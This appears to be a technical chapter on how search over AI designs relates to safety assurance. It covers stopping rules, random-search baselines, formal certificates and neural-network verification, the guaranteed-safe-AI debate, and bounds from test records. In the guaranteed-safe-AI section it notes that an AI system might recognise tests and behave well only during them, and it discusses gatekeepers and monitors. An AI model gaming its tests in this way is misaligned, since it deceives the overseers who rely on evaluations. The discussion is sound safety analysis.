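After 150 draws, the next draw has a 1 in 151 chance of producing a new best design, and the next 150 draws together have a 50% chance. The formula does not give the size of the improvement.

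Repeated local search provides more information, because separate runs can end at the same design. In multistart, each run starts with a random design and improves it step by step until it reaches a local optimum, which no small change can improve. The *basin* of an optimum is the set of starting designs from which the search reaches it. If 100 runs keep ending at the same few optima, there are probably few others with large basins.

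Boender and Rinnooy Kan, in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, made this precise. They start from a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs before the search. It treats every possible number of optima as equally likely and, for any given number, every way of dividing the space among their basins as equally likely. If n runs have found w distinct optima, Bayes' theorem then gives these results:

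- The expected number of optima is w(n − 1)/(n − w − 2).
- The expected share of the space covered by the basins of the optima found so far is (n − w − 1)(n + w)/(n(n − 1)).
- The chance that the next run finds a new optimum is w(w + 1)/(n(n − 1)).
- The chance that the search has found every optimum is the product of (n − 1 − i)/(n − 1 + i) for i from 1 to w.

Suppose 100 runs have found ten optima. The expected total number of optima is then 10 × 99/88 = 11.25. The basins of the ten cover an expected 98.9% of the space, so the next run has a 1.1% chance of finding a new optimum. The chance that no others exist is still only about 33%. Any missing optima probably have small basins, but one of them could be the best.

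The simplest stopping rule ends the search when the expected number of optima, rounded to a whole number, equals the number found. With ten optima found, this happens after 233 runs, when the chance that no others exist is about 62%. If the search continues without finding a new optimum, that chance reaches 95% at about 2,150 runs.

Boender and Rinnooy Kan also derived four stopping rules that balance the effort of more runs against the loss from stopping too soon, and tried them on seven standard functions with between two and ten minima. The search had to roughly double its total number of runs to find each new minimum. On the function with ten minima, three of the rules stopped the search too early, and the fourth let it run about twice as long as necessary.

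The prior matters most when the design the developer wants has a tiny basin. If there are 11 optima, the prior gives any particular one only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of having a basin smaller than a millionth of the space. It is therefore unsuitable for a developer who thinks safe designs may be that hard to reach. Boender and Rinnooy Kan defend it for users who know little or nothing about the problem, and note that other priors also work but take more computation.

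Their formulas also ignore the scores. A later approach, in *Optimal and sub-optimal stopping rules for the Multistart algorithm in global optimization*, stops when the expected benefit of finding a better optimum is too small to justify further searches. Both approaches depend on recognising when two runs have reached the same optimum. If a language model writes a different program in every run, w equals n, and the formulas give no estimate.

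### Design spaces with a known optimum

Another approach is to test the search method on a space small enough to evaluate completely. Researchers did this for neural architecture search, the automated choice of how a neural network's layers connect. By 2018 many such methods had reported good networks, but they used different search spaces and training procedures, so it was hard to tell how much the search contributed to the results.

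In 2019 Chris Ying and colleagues released NAS-Bench-101, a table of results for all of the roughly 423,000 distinct networks in one small space. They trained each network three times at each of four training lengths on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. With the table, anyone could simulate a search hundreds of times by looking up scores, and measure how far each result fell short of the best network in the space. In their comparison, an evolutionary method came closer to the optimum than random search did.

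Random search has done surprisingly well at finding neural network designs. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search that stopped training poor candidates early did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method. Kaicheng Yu and colleagues compared several methods with random choice from the same search spaces and found similar results on average. One likely reason is that people had designed the spaces so well that most networks in them were good. More than half of the networks in NAS-Bench-101 classify over 90% of the test images correctly, and the best averages about 94%.

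A complete table of results for every design in a space shows the true rank of whatever a search returns and its true gap from the optimum. Applying that finding to a larger space relies on analogy. The analogy is weakest for rare designs, because a method that reliably finds one of many good networks may still miss the only safe one.

### Random baselines for programs and agents

The space of all agent programs is far too large for such a table. Recent studies instead compare their results with the best published scores, rival systems, human designs or, in some cases, random sampling. But Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) say in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* that authors typically do not compare complex evolutionary systems with simpler alternatives.

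One study compared the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve with two baselines. Random sampling asks a language model for a solution from scratch many times and keeps the best. Sequential sampling also shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores. On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method per problem, random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and sequential sampling did so on six. Because of the expense, ShinkaEvolve was run only once on each problem. On ten programming problems that involve designing good heuristics, each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

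The system's own paper, *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), reports that choosing parent programs by score works better than random search or hill climbing, which always builds on the best program so far. Gideoni and colleagues also found that random search did worse on circle packing, getting 2.632 from random sampling and 2.63598 from ShinkaEvolve.

The verdict on hill climbing is harder to reconcile with the record packing of Beck and colleagues, who used a form of it. In each round, they request 512 edits of the best program so far from the model and replace that program if one of the edits does at least as well. The difference in budgets may explain the conflict, since the best method with few attempts may not be the best with many. ShinkaEvolve's published circle-packing run lasted 150 generations, while the record packing took 14 rounds, or 7,168 requests to the model.

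Several different searches can stop at the same score because of the search space people gave them, even when a better score is possible. On one problem studied by Gideoni and colleagues, where lower scores are better, ShinkaEvolve, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and two baselines all reached 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482 on the same budget.

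On a problem about sums and differences of sets, every method Beck and colleagues tried scored about 1.110 in its best run, but AlphaEvolve had reached 1.158 and the best published result was 1.21. The gap between their best design and the optimum is therefore at least 0.10. A better published design gives a lower bound on this gap, just as a ceiling on the possible score gives an upper bound.

Other comparisons are narrower. *TurboEvolve* (2026) reruns rival systems at matched cost. It also tests one component of the search with a control that requests programs separately instead of several at once, keeping the same parent program and archive. *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (Ding, Cheshmi and colleagues, 2026) evolves programs that manage an agent's memory of past conversations. Its main results compare these with five human-designed systems and two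 simple methods. On one benchmark, the best evolved program answered 87.9% of questions correctly and the best alternative 80.9%. This is good evidence that the search beat existing designs, but random sampling from the same space might have beaten them too.

*AgentGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) includes a control close to random sampling. The system launches coding agents on 16 data-science competitions and gives later agents the files of successful earlier ones. In the control, every agent starts from scratch. On average, the full system beat 71.1% of human teams, the control beat 65.8% under the same stopping rule, and AIDE, a rival search system with the same language model, beat 57.6%. Fresh starts therefore account for more than half of the full system's lead over AIDE, although AIDE used much less computation. The benefit of passing on files is uncertain, since the 95% interval for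 the difference between the full system and the control runs from −0.8 to 12.3 percentage points.

The control also fits the formula for independent draws. With the same number of new agents in each round, the chance that round t produces a new best design is 1/t, which averages about 14% over rounds 2 to 20. The control's best design improved in 15.5% of those rounds. With inherited files, the figure was 75%. The formula can therefore badly underestimate the value of further search when each round builds on earlier results.

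The agents were poor judges of when to stop. Tan and colleagues also allowed a single agent 180 attempts in each competition. It stopped before using 90% of them in 14 of the 16 competitions, after a median of 22.5 scored experiments, usually citing convergence or noise. Yet in 11 of those 14, it had recorded its best score in the last fifth of its experiments. The full system, which ran 4.7 times as many experiments overall, also found a design that scored better on the development data in 11 of the 14.

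## Designs found by chance and proved safe afterwards

A proof can show that a design is safe in every scenario, which a high score or rank can't. The proof doesn't refer to the search, so it holds even if the search found the design by luck, no matter how many candidates failed first or who wrote the program that proposed them.

This idea comes from computer security. The kernel, the core program of an operating system, sometimes has to run code from strangers. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the stranger do the hard part by supplying a formal proof that the code obeys the kernel's public safety policy. The kernel checks the proof and runs the code only if the proof is valid. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* stresses that this check is quick and requires neither cryptography nor outside help. If an attacker alters the code on the way,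 the old proof will be valid for the altered version only if that version also obeys the policy.

A search over AI designs can work the same way. Suppose the search must attach a certificate of safety to each design it returns, and the checker is *sound*, meaning that it accepts only certificates of true claims. The checker then has no chance of accepting an unsafe design, however many candidates it checks. A test on random scenarios has some chance of passing each unsafe design, so the chance that at least one passes grows as more of them are tested.

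This approach works only if the checker is correct. If it has a bug, a search that submits a million certificates may well find a false one that the checker accepts, and running the checker again will give the same result. But a checker can be small enough for people to inspect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that finding a design with a proof is much harder than checking the proof, which takes only a few hundred lines of human-written code.

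### Certificates for a controller

Controllers, which are policies that steer a physical system, show how a search can produce a design and its certificate together. Let x be the distance by which a machine has drifted from its target. Without control, the drift grows at the rate x³. The controller pushes back in proportion to the drift, so that

dx/dt = x³ − kx.

The search has to choose k. The developer wants the machine to return to 0 from any drift between −2 and 2.

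A *Lyapunov function* can prove this without simulating any paths. It is a function V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else in the region, and always falling as the system moves, except at the target. V works like height in a bowl, where a ball that always rolls downhill ends up at the bottom. For V = x², the rate of change is

dV/dt = 2x · dx/dt = 2x²(x² − k),

which is negative, for x other than 0, exactly when x² < k.

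*Counterexample-guided synthesis* looks for a suitable design and certificate as follows:

1. Propose a design and a certificate that meet the conditions at every state on a short list.
2. Search the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
3. If there is one, add it to the list and return to step 1.
4. Stop only when a complete verifier establishes that no such state exists.

Suppose the list starts with drifts of 0.5 and 1. The proposal k = 1.5 meets the condition at both, but the verifier finds a violation at x = 1.5, where x² is 2.25. With that state on the list, k must exceed 2.25, so the next proposal might be 3. The verifier then finds a violation at x = 1.8, where x² is 3.24, and the search proposes 4.5. A violation would now need x² to be at least 4.5, but x² is at most 4 throughout the region, so k = 4.5 provably meets the condition everywhere in it.

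Random testing cannot replace the complete verifier. With k = 3.98, the condition fails only for drifts larger than about 1.995, which make up 0.25% of the region. From a drift of 1.998, for example, the machine moves away from its target faster and faster. A test of 300 random states has a 47% chance of missing all of these drifts.

In research on this method, V is often a neural network. The verifier in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) is an SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas about numbers as well as true-or-false variables. The solver searches for a counterexample, a state other than the target where V is not positive or does not fall. If it finds one, the method adds that state and random points near it to the training samples. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) calls methods that rely instead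 on simulation and numerical optimisation "in general unsound".

A *barrier certificate* proves that the system never enters an unsafe state, whether or not it reaches a target. It is a function B that is zero or negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and falling wherever it equals zero. The system cannot become unsafe because B would have to rise through zero, where it is falling.

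Suppose the machine always starts with a drift x of at most 1, and only drifts of 2 or more are unsafe. Let B = x² − 1.2, which is negative at every starting drift and positive at every unsafe one. With k = 1.5, B changes at a rate of 2 × 1.2 × (1.2 − 1.5) = −0.72 where x² = 1.2. Because B is falling there, it can never rise from negative to positive, so the controller that failed the first requirement is provably safe under this one.

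The loop may never end. The space may contain no suitable design, or a suitable design may need a type of certificate that the search does not cover.

Any method can generate the proposals, because only those that pass the verifier are accepted. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) cites work from as early as 2015 that used counterexamples to find Lyapunov functions. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes certificates, and an SMT solver or Lean verifies them.

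### Verifying a trained network

Many AI designs contain a neural network that was trained without any proof that it is safe. A verifier then has to check whether any input in a given region makes the trained network produce a forbidden output. For an image classifier, the region might be every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1/255 of the brightness range at each pixel, and a forbidden output would be any category other than the one the network assigns to that photograph.

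In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues showed that this question is NP-complete for ReLU networks, in which each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). The question is this hard because such networks can encode logical formulas. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a unit that computes max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause "a or b or not c" fails and 0 if it holds. With one such unit per clause, and two more per variable to rule out values between 0 and 1, a network can be built to have a forbidden input exactly when the formula has a solution.

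Even a modest network can be extremely hard to verify. Heule's puzzle with 161 numbers and five colours could be encoded in a network with 805 inputs and about 34,000 hidden units. Proving that this network has no forbidden input would amount to repeating Heule's giant proof.

Most networks are easier to verify than that. The leading verifiers combine *bound propagation*, which calculates the range of values each unit can take, with branching, which splits the problem into cases. For example, a network with one input x between 0 and 2 might output max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), with outputs above 1.5 forbidden. The first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so these ranges show only that the output is at most 2.

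Splitting at x = 1 completes the proof. Below 1, the first unit is at most 1 and the second is 0, so the output is at most 1. Above 1, both units are active, so the output is x − (x − 1) = 1. In general, m units that could be either active or inactive can lead to 2^m cases. The best tools need fewer splits because they propagate linear expressions in x instead of plain ranges.

An annual competition shows how far this has come. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. The following year's contest had 13 tools and 24 sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The networks varied widely in size:

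| Network | Parameters | Property to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a model of a quadrotor drone | 275 | A Lyapunov function falls within a ring of states |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | The certificate's conditions hold in the whole state space |
| Classifiers of sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence gets the same category |
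| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice on turning meets ten rules |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of 1/255 per pixel leave the category unchanged |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values leave the category unchanged |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving that 1,982 had no violation and finding one in each of the other 1,182. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that tries to find a violation and then propagates bounds without branching, settled 1,551.

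These results are strong but cover narrow properties, mostly the effects of small changes to particular inputs. The sentence classifiers take as input 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from each sentence, and the proofs do not cover that model. The two vision transformers are deliberately shallow and narrow so that verification tools can handle them, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

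Networks trained to be verifiable can still be hard to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, the verifier α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of 60,000 problems on six image networks trained for this purpose. On the worst of the six, it failed to settle 14%.

The competition also treats each network in isolation. A separate contest, ARCH-COMP, covers the behaviour of whole systems that contain a neural network, such as a vehicle with a learned controller (Sasaki, 2026).

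### A solver's answer and a checkable proof

Anyone can check a reported violation, but when a verifier reports that there is none, users must trust a large, complicated program. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools that at least once gave an incorrect answer or claimed a violation without supplying a valid one. The counts range from 1 for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate, whose developer traced part of its poor result to a last-minute bug.

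These counts may miss some errors because the organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they catch a false claim of safety only if another tool finds a violation. Some problem sets are designed to address this. One consists of 100 encoded formulas with known answers, and another contains hidden violations that are hard to find with standard searches.

Two of the entries show why the source of an answer matters. SobolBox samples inputs, improves the most promising ones by stochastic search, and reports a network as safe if the outputs it has computed stay within the permitted range. Its developer describes these reports as high-confidence but unsound. The verifier Vibecheck came second overall and has no errors on the list, but its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding agent, which, like random search, is a process nobody has proved reliable.

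The checkable record of case splits described earlier would remove the need to trust the tool. The competition does not yet require one, though its organisers name this as a longer-term goal. For now, a verifier's report of safety is good evidence but not a proof that others can check.

Proofs from many verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round at every step, so the order of operations can change the result. Ladner and colleagues warn that a violation very close to the boundary may appear or disappear depending on such details.

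### What no procedure can decide

The difficulties so far concern computing time, since a computer could in principle always find the answer for a fixed network with finitely many possible inputs. That is not always possible for programs that can run indefinitely and use unlimited memory. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any property of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

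No procedure can always tell whether a program ever issues a forbidden command. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program P eventually stops. We would write a second program that runs P with its outputs switched off and then issues the command. This second program is unsafe exactly when P stops, so checking its safety would tell us whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

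The theorem matters for searches that rewrite the code around a model, because that code can contain loops of any length. But it rules out only a procedure that gives the correct answer for every program. A developer can avoid the problem by accepting only programs that come with a valid proof, because checking a proof always finishes.

Requiring a proof excludes some safe programs, because every sound proof system leaves some of them unproved. If a sound system could prove them all, a computer could decide whether any program is safe by running it while searching through all possible proofs. Eventually, either the run would reveal a failure or the search would find a proof. Rice's theorem rules out such a procedure.

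In the running example, 1,000 of the million configurations are safe. If a prover can find certificates for only 100 of these, the developer needs about 30,000 random draws for a 95% chance of including one with a proof, compared with about 3,000 if the prover could certify all 1,000. Requiring a proof keeps out every unsafe configuration, but in this case it makes the search ten times as long.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

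Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to advanced AI. *Guaranteed safe AI*, their name for a family of research programmes, has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, the *specification* states which effects are acceptable, and the *verifier* provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. For the drifting machine, the world model is the equation for dx/dt, the specification is the limit on the drift, and the verifier is whatever proves that x² stays below k.

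They argue that testing cannot give enough assurance for dangerous systems, because it assumes that the test inputs resemble those the system will meet in use. A system that recognises tests and behaves well only during them would break that assumption. Critics mostly accept this point but doubt that the three parts can be built for the systems that matter.

The most basic objection is that proofs apply only to simplified models of the world. Andrew Dickson, quoted in Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that they "will not be guarantees about the world itself". His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, where the proofs covered the software but not the landing.

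Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replies that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, it can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. Such a model, called a *sound overapproximation*, includes everything that can really happen and perhaps more.

For example, suppose the drifting machine's true rate of drift can differ from the equation by up to 3 in either direction, in any pattern over time. Let k = 4.5, and take B = x² − 2.25, which is zero at drifts of 1.5 and −1.5. At 1.5, the rate is at most 3.375 − 6.75 + 3 = −0.375, so the machine still moves inward, and by symmetry it does so at −1.5 as well. The barrier therefore holds against every such disturbance, regardless of how likely each one is. However, the Lyapunov proof fails, because the machine may no longer settle at 0.

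The proof still depends on the figure of 3, which has to come from measurement, so the world model now needs the testing that the design would have needed. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this guarantees only 37%. Guaranteeing 95% over the same number of steps requires an ε of at most about 1 in 19,500. By the rule of three, establishing this with 95% confidence would take around 58,000 independent observations without an error, under the conditions that the chosen policy will create.

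There can still be a benefit, because one well-tested world model can be used for many designs. But a search may favour designs that do well because of errors in the model, and those designs may lead to conditions that nobody has observed. Dalrymple and colleagues say developers should assume conditions will change, since powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

They also argue that AI can only be dangerous if accurate world models are possible, because an AI system needs good predictions to carry out complicated plans reliably. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a safety proof needs bounds that hold along every path, not just good predictions along the one path a plan follows. Their other reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down for others to examine.

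### Writing the specification

The second premise is that people can state precisely what counts as safe. For a drone or a power grid, engineers can often list the states to avoid. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because harm is vague and depends on many facts about the world. A measurable stand-in for harm may work in ordinary cases but fail once a search selects designs that score well on it.

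Ammann responds that the approach suits domains with solid science, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and she does not consider it promising for chatbots. Within those domains, a specification can be cautious and rule out some harmless actions.

A cautious specification can also leave the difficult judgement to people. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, gives the example of machines that synthesise DNA. The machine could refuse every sequence that a safety board has not approved, so it would not need to predict which sequences are dangerous. The proof would then only have to show that the machine makes nothing outside the approved list.

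This leaves the problem of what an AI system might do to the people who read its output. Ammann says the approach is meant for systems capable enough to exploit human psychology, and a commenter on her post asked how anyone could write a sound overapproximation of that. As a defence, Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only one that meets the specification. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If eight answers were acceptable, choosing one of them or declining could convey about 3.2 bits. The same commenter asked what share of economically valuable work this restriction would allow.

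### Getting the proof

The third premise is that a verifier can produce strong enough guarantees. Dickson objects that advocates expect proofs of a 0% failure rate for complex systems in the physical world. Agustín Martínez Suñé disputes this description because the specification may allow a small probability of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for a proof that people can read and check. At level 6, a test procedure would cover every possible input if it ran forever. Like the convergence theorems for stochastic search, this gives no assurance at any particular time. Dalrymple and colleagues say strong guarantees require level 8 or higher, where there is at least a bound on what a finite run has left uncovered.

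Omohundro agrees with the critic Zac Hatfield-Dodds that proving properties of a large language model's weights is unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. He instead proposes a *gatekeeper* that blocks any answer without a valid proof that it meets the specification. The AI system has to supply this proof, but may compute the answer in any way. This is proof-carrying code applied to individual actions. Each action has to be proved safe instead of the whole system, but the gatekeeper also blocks safe actions that nobody can prove safe.

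Ammann describes a related design that pairs an advanced controller with a simple backup. Before each step, a verifier checks that the backup could still bring the system back to safety after the next two steps. If not, the backup takes over. In the drift example, the controller with k = 4.5 provably brings the machine back from any drift up to 2. A policy of unknown quality, found by any search, could therefore steer the machine as long as the drift is certain to stay within that limit until the next check. The proof has to cover only the backup and the short period before it can take over.

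In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He also complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, but to current and near-future AI in general when arguing that the work is important. Another commenter replied that the proposal was less than a year old and that funded projects would test it.

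Hatfield-Dodds' complaint about scope is hard to answer, since Ammann's own list of suitable domains leaves out the open-ended conversations that many people use AI for. Hatfield-Dodds is less convincing when he says that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if its safety were guaranteed. The guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and a monitor can detect when the model is wrong.

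The two sides disagree about how much AI will help. Ammann expects it to make formal models and proofs much easier to produce. Vibecheck's second place and the Lean proofs in Lehre's experiments support her view on proofs, at least for well-defined mathematical questions. Neither result is evidence that AI can write an accurate model of the world or a specification that captures what people mean by safe.

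## What a clean test record shows about one design

Most AI designs have no proof of safety, so the main evidence for their safety is their test record. In the simplest case, the developer finalizes the design before testing, runs it on independent random scenarios and sees no failure. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean tests give 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 3 in 10,000. Even a probability this low can matter, because people use a popular AI system far more often than anyone tests it. Over 100 million uses, a failure probability of 3 in 10,000 means about 30,000 failures.

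After n clean tests, the bound allows an average of 3m/n failures in m uses. The developer would need 300 million clean tests to lower this to one failure in 100 million uses. Even if the design is used only as many times as it was tested, the bound allows an average of three failures, which would make the chance of at least one about 95%.

All of this applies to a single, unchanging design. If the developer repairs the design after a failure, the result is a new design and needs new tests. A design the developer chose because it passed its tests needs a different calculation, which the next section gives.

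### When the bound applies

The rule requires independent tests. A developer might draw 100 question templates at random and fill in each one in 100 ways. If the template alone determines whether the design fails, the 10,000 tests carry no more information than 100 would. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.03% to 3%, or up to three million failures in 100 million uses.

Tests can also influence one another if the design keeps a memory or changes files on its computer. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, recommends restoring the program and its whole environment to the same state before each test. This removes the influence, but the results apply only to uses that start from that state.

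The scenarios the design meets in use must also come from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose a design always fails in one kind of scenario, which makes up 1 in 10,000 test scenarios but 1 in 100 of those in use. The 10,000 tests have a 37% chance of including no such scenario, and the design would then fail about a million times in 100 million uses. If the developer knows that no scenario is more than k times as likely in use as in testing, the bound becomes 3k/n. Here k is 100, so the bound is 3%.

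Finally, the judge has to recognise failures. If it notices only a share s of them, the bound rises to 3/(sn), so a judge that overlooks half of all failures raises the number of tests needed from 30,000 to 60,000. If the judge never recognises a certain kind of failure, testing gives no information about that kind, however many tests are run. Böhme's example is a tool that detects memory errors in software but cannot recognise an attack that gives someone unauthorised privileges.

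### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers faced this problem earlier with aircraft software. The most critical functions of a passenger aircraft should fail less than once in a billion flying hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 342 years. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing alone cannot establish such low failure rates, as did Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini.

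Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the system fails only if several versions fail together. Suppose there are two versions, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both versions fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But if one in every thousand failures of the first version coincides with a failure of the second, both fail together once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often if the limit is once in a billion hours. Ruling out coincidences this rare would again take hundreds of millions of hours of testing.

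Developers can't assume that failures are independent either. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together much more often than independent versions would have. A developer who multiplies the failure rates of an AI system and its safety monitor also assumes that the two fail independently, which may not be true.

The argument is weaker when tests take little time and effort. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) reports that Google's automated testing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 programs. If one program got 200 billion of these without a failure, and they were independent draws from real use, a single day would bound its failure probability at about 1.5 in 100 billion. But the service generates inputs to provoke errors, so the calculation shows only that the number of tests is not always the obstacle.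 An AI agent that spends an hour on each task is closer to the aircraft case, because 10,000 tests take more than a year of running time and someone has to judge every result.

Some engineers have doubted that software tests give any information about untested cases. Böhme describes John Rushby's 1992 argument that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour varies continuously, but software can behave quite differently on nearly identical inputs. This is a good objection to inferring that one input is safe because a similar one was. It does not affect the rule of three, which relies on choosing tests at random and bounds only how often failures occur.

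Littlewood and Strigini considered what evidence from outside the tests could add, using Bayes' theorem to combine it with the test record. If all failure rates are equally likely beforehand, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is

t/(t + s).

A second period as long as the first therefore has only a 50% chance of being free of failures. If we count tests instead of hours, a design that has passed 10,000 tests without a failure has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through 100 million uses without one. Anyone who wants to be confident that a design will run without failure for much longer than it was tested needs strong reasons for confidence before testing.

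Prior evidence helps most if it supports the claim that the design never fails. Suppose a developer is 50% confident of this, based on an argument about how the design works. The developer doesn't know how often the design would fail if the claim is wrong, and so assumes the least favourable failure probability. After 10,000 clean tests, the chance that the next 10,000 uses are free of failures is at least 83%. For the next 100 million uses, the guaranteed chance is just over 50%, barely higher than before testing. A design that fails once in a million uses would rarely fail in 10,000 tests but would almost certainly fail in 100 million uses.

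The 50% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini looked at the quality of the development process, experience with earlier systems, separately written versions and formal proofs, and concluded that none of these could support the extreme requirements of their time. A track record would need to include about 300 designs from the same process, all known to be free of failures, to give 95% confidence that at least 99% of the process's designs never fail. Such evidence will usually be even weaker for a design from a random search, because nobody chose its parts for reasons that others can examine.

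### Counting the behaviours seen only once

A test record contains more information than the number of failures. In *STADS*, Böhme treats testing like a biologist's survey of a rainforest. Each test input is an animal, and the program's behaviour on it is the animal's species. If many species have turned up only once, the survey has probably missed many others.

The *discovery probability* is the chance that the next test shows a kind of behaviour that no earlier test has shown. A standard estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

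f₁/n,

where n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of kinds of behaviour seen exactly once. To see why, put the n tests in a random order. The last one shows something new exactly when its kind occurs nowhere else in the record. With independent tests, any test is equally likely to be last, so the chance of this is f₁/n. The chance for one further test is about the same.

For example, a developer might sort 1,000 test runs of an agent into 40 kinds of behaviour, of which 12 occur once and 6 occur twice. The next run has an estimated 1.2% chance of showing a new kind of behaviour. A related formula estimates the number of undiscovered kinds as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice. This gives 144/12 = 12, so the developer has probably seen about 40 of 52 kinds.

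Böhme applied these formulas to fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to find ones that crash it. He ran a fuzzer called AFL for a week on an image-processing library that many web browsers use, and the library never crashed. He defined a kind of behaviour as the path an input took through the code and whether it caused a crash. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the discovery probability was about 7 in a million, or one new path for every 142,000 inputs. After 24 hours it had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

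Böhme proposes the discovery probability as an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals an error, since an error that nobody has seen is a new kind of behaviour. But if the tests are independent and the judge recognises every failure, the rule of three gives a bound of about 0.05 in a million for 63.6 million clean inputs, roughly 150 times lower than the discovery probability.

The discovery probability is more useful when the judge is unreliable. In the agent example, people could examine one run of each of the 40 kinds instead of all 1,000 runs. If they find all 40 acceptable, and if all runs of the same kind are equally safe, the chance of an unacceptable run is at most 1.2%, the chance that a run is of a new kind. The second condition is hard to meet, because two runs can look alike but differ in a detail that affects safety.

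The main objection is that AFL's inputs are not independent. When an input reaches a new path, AFL keeps it and produces variations of it, so each discovery changes which inputs come next. The possible orders of the tests are therefore no longer equally likely. Böhme also notes that the statistics cover only inputs that this fuzzer can produce from its starting files.

His results suggest that the error from this is tolerable in long runs but can be large early on. Across six programs and a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, he found fairly small errors that shrank as the runs went on. But ten minutes into testing the image library, one forecast predicted that the share of code the tests had run would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes, and it rose to 83.3%. The estimate of undiscovered paths was much too high at first. At 12 hours it implied that about 1,430 paths remained, but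 AFL found only 448 more in the rest of the week, and the estimate of those still undiscovered was then 16.

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, doubts that such a total means much. He argues from results like Rice's theorem that modern software has a practically unlimited supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities, and recommends fast repairs and resilient systems over trying to find them all. Both views can be right, since Böhme's total covers only what one fuzzer can reach. Even an unlimited number of flaws can have a tiny combined probability of being triggered in ordinary use. The number matters more when there is an attacker, who needs to find only one flaw.

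### Forecasts from the riskiest queries

A design can also pass a test that it would sometimes fail. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that gets a harmless answer in a test might get a harmful one once in a thousand attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the query's *elicitation probability* and use it to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test set.

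The method is as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest scores, and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries.

The line has the form ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where a and b come from the fit. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is straight in the tail.

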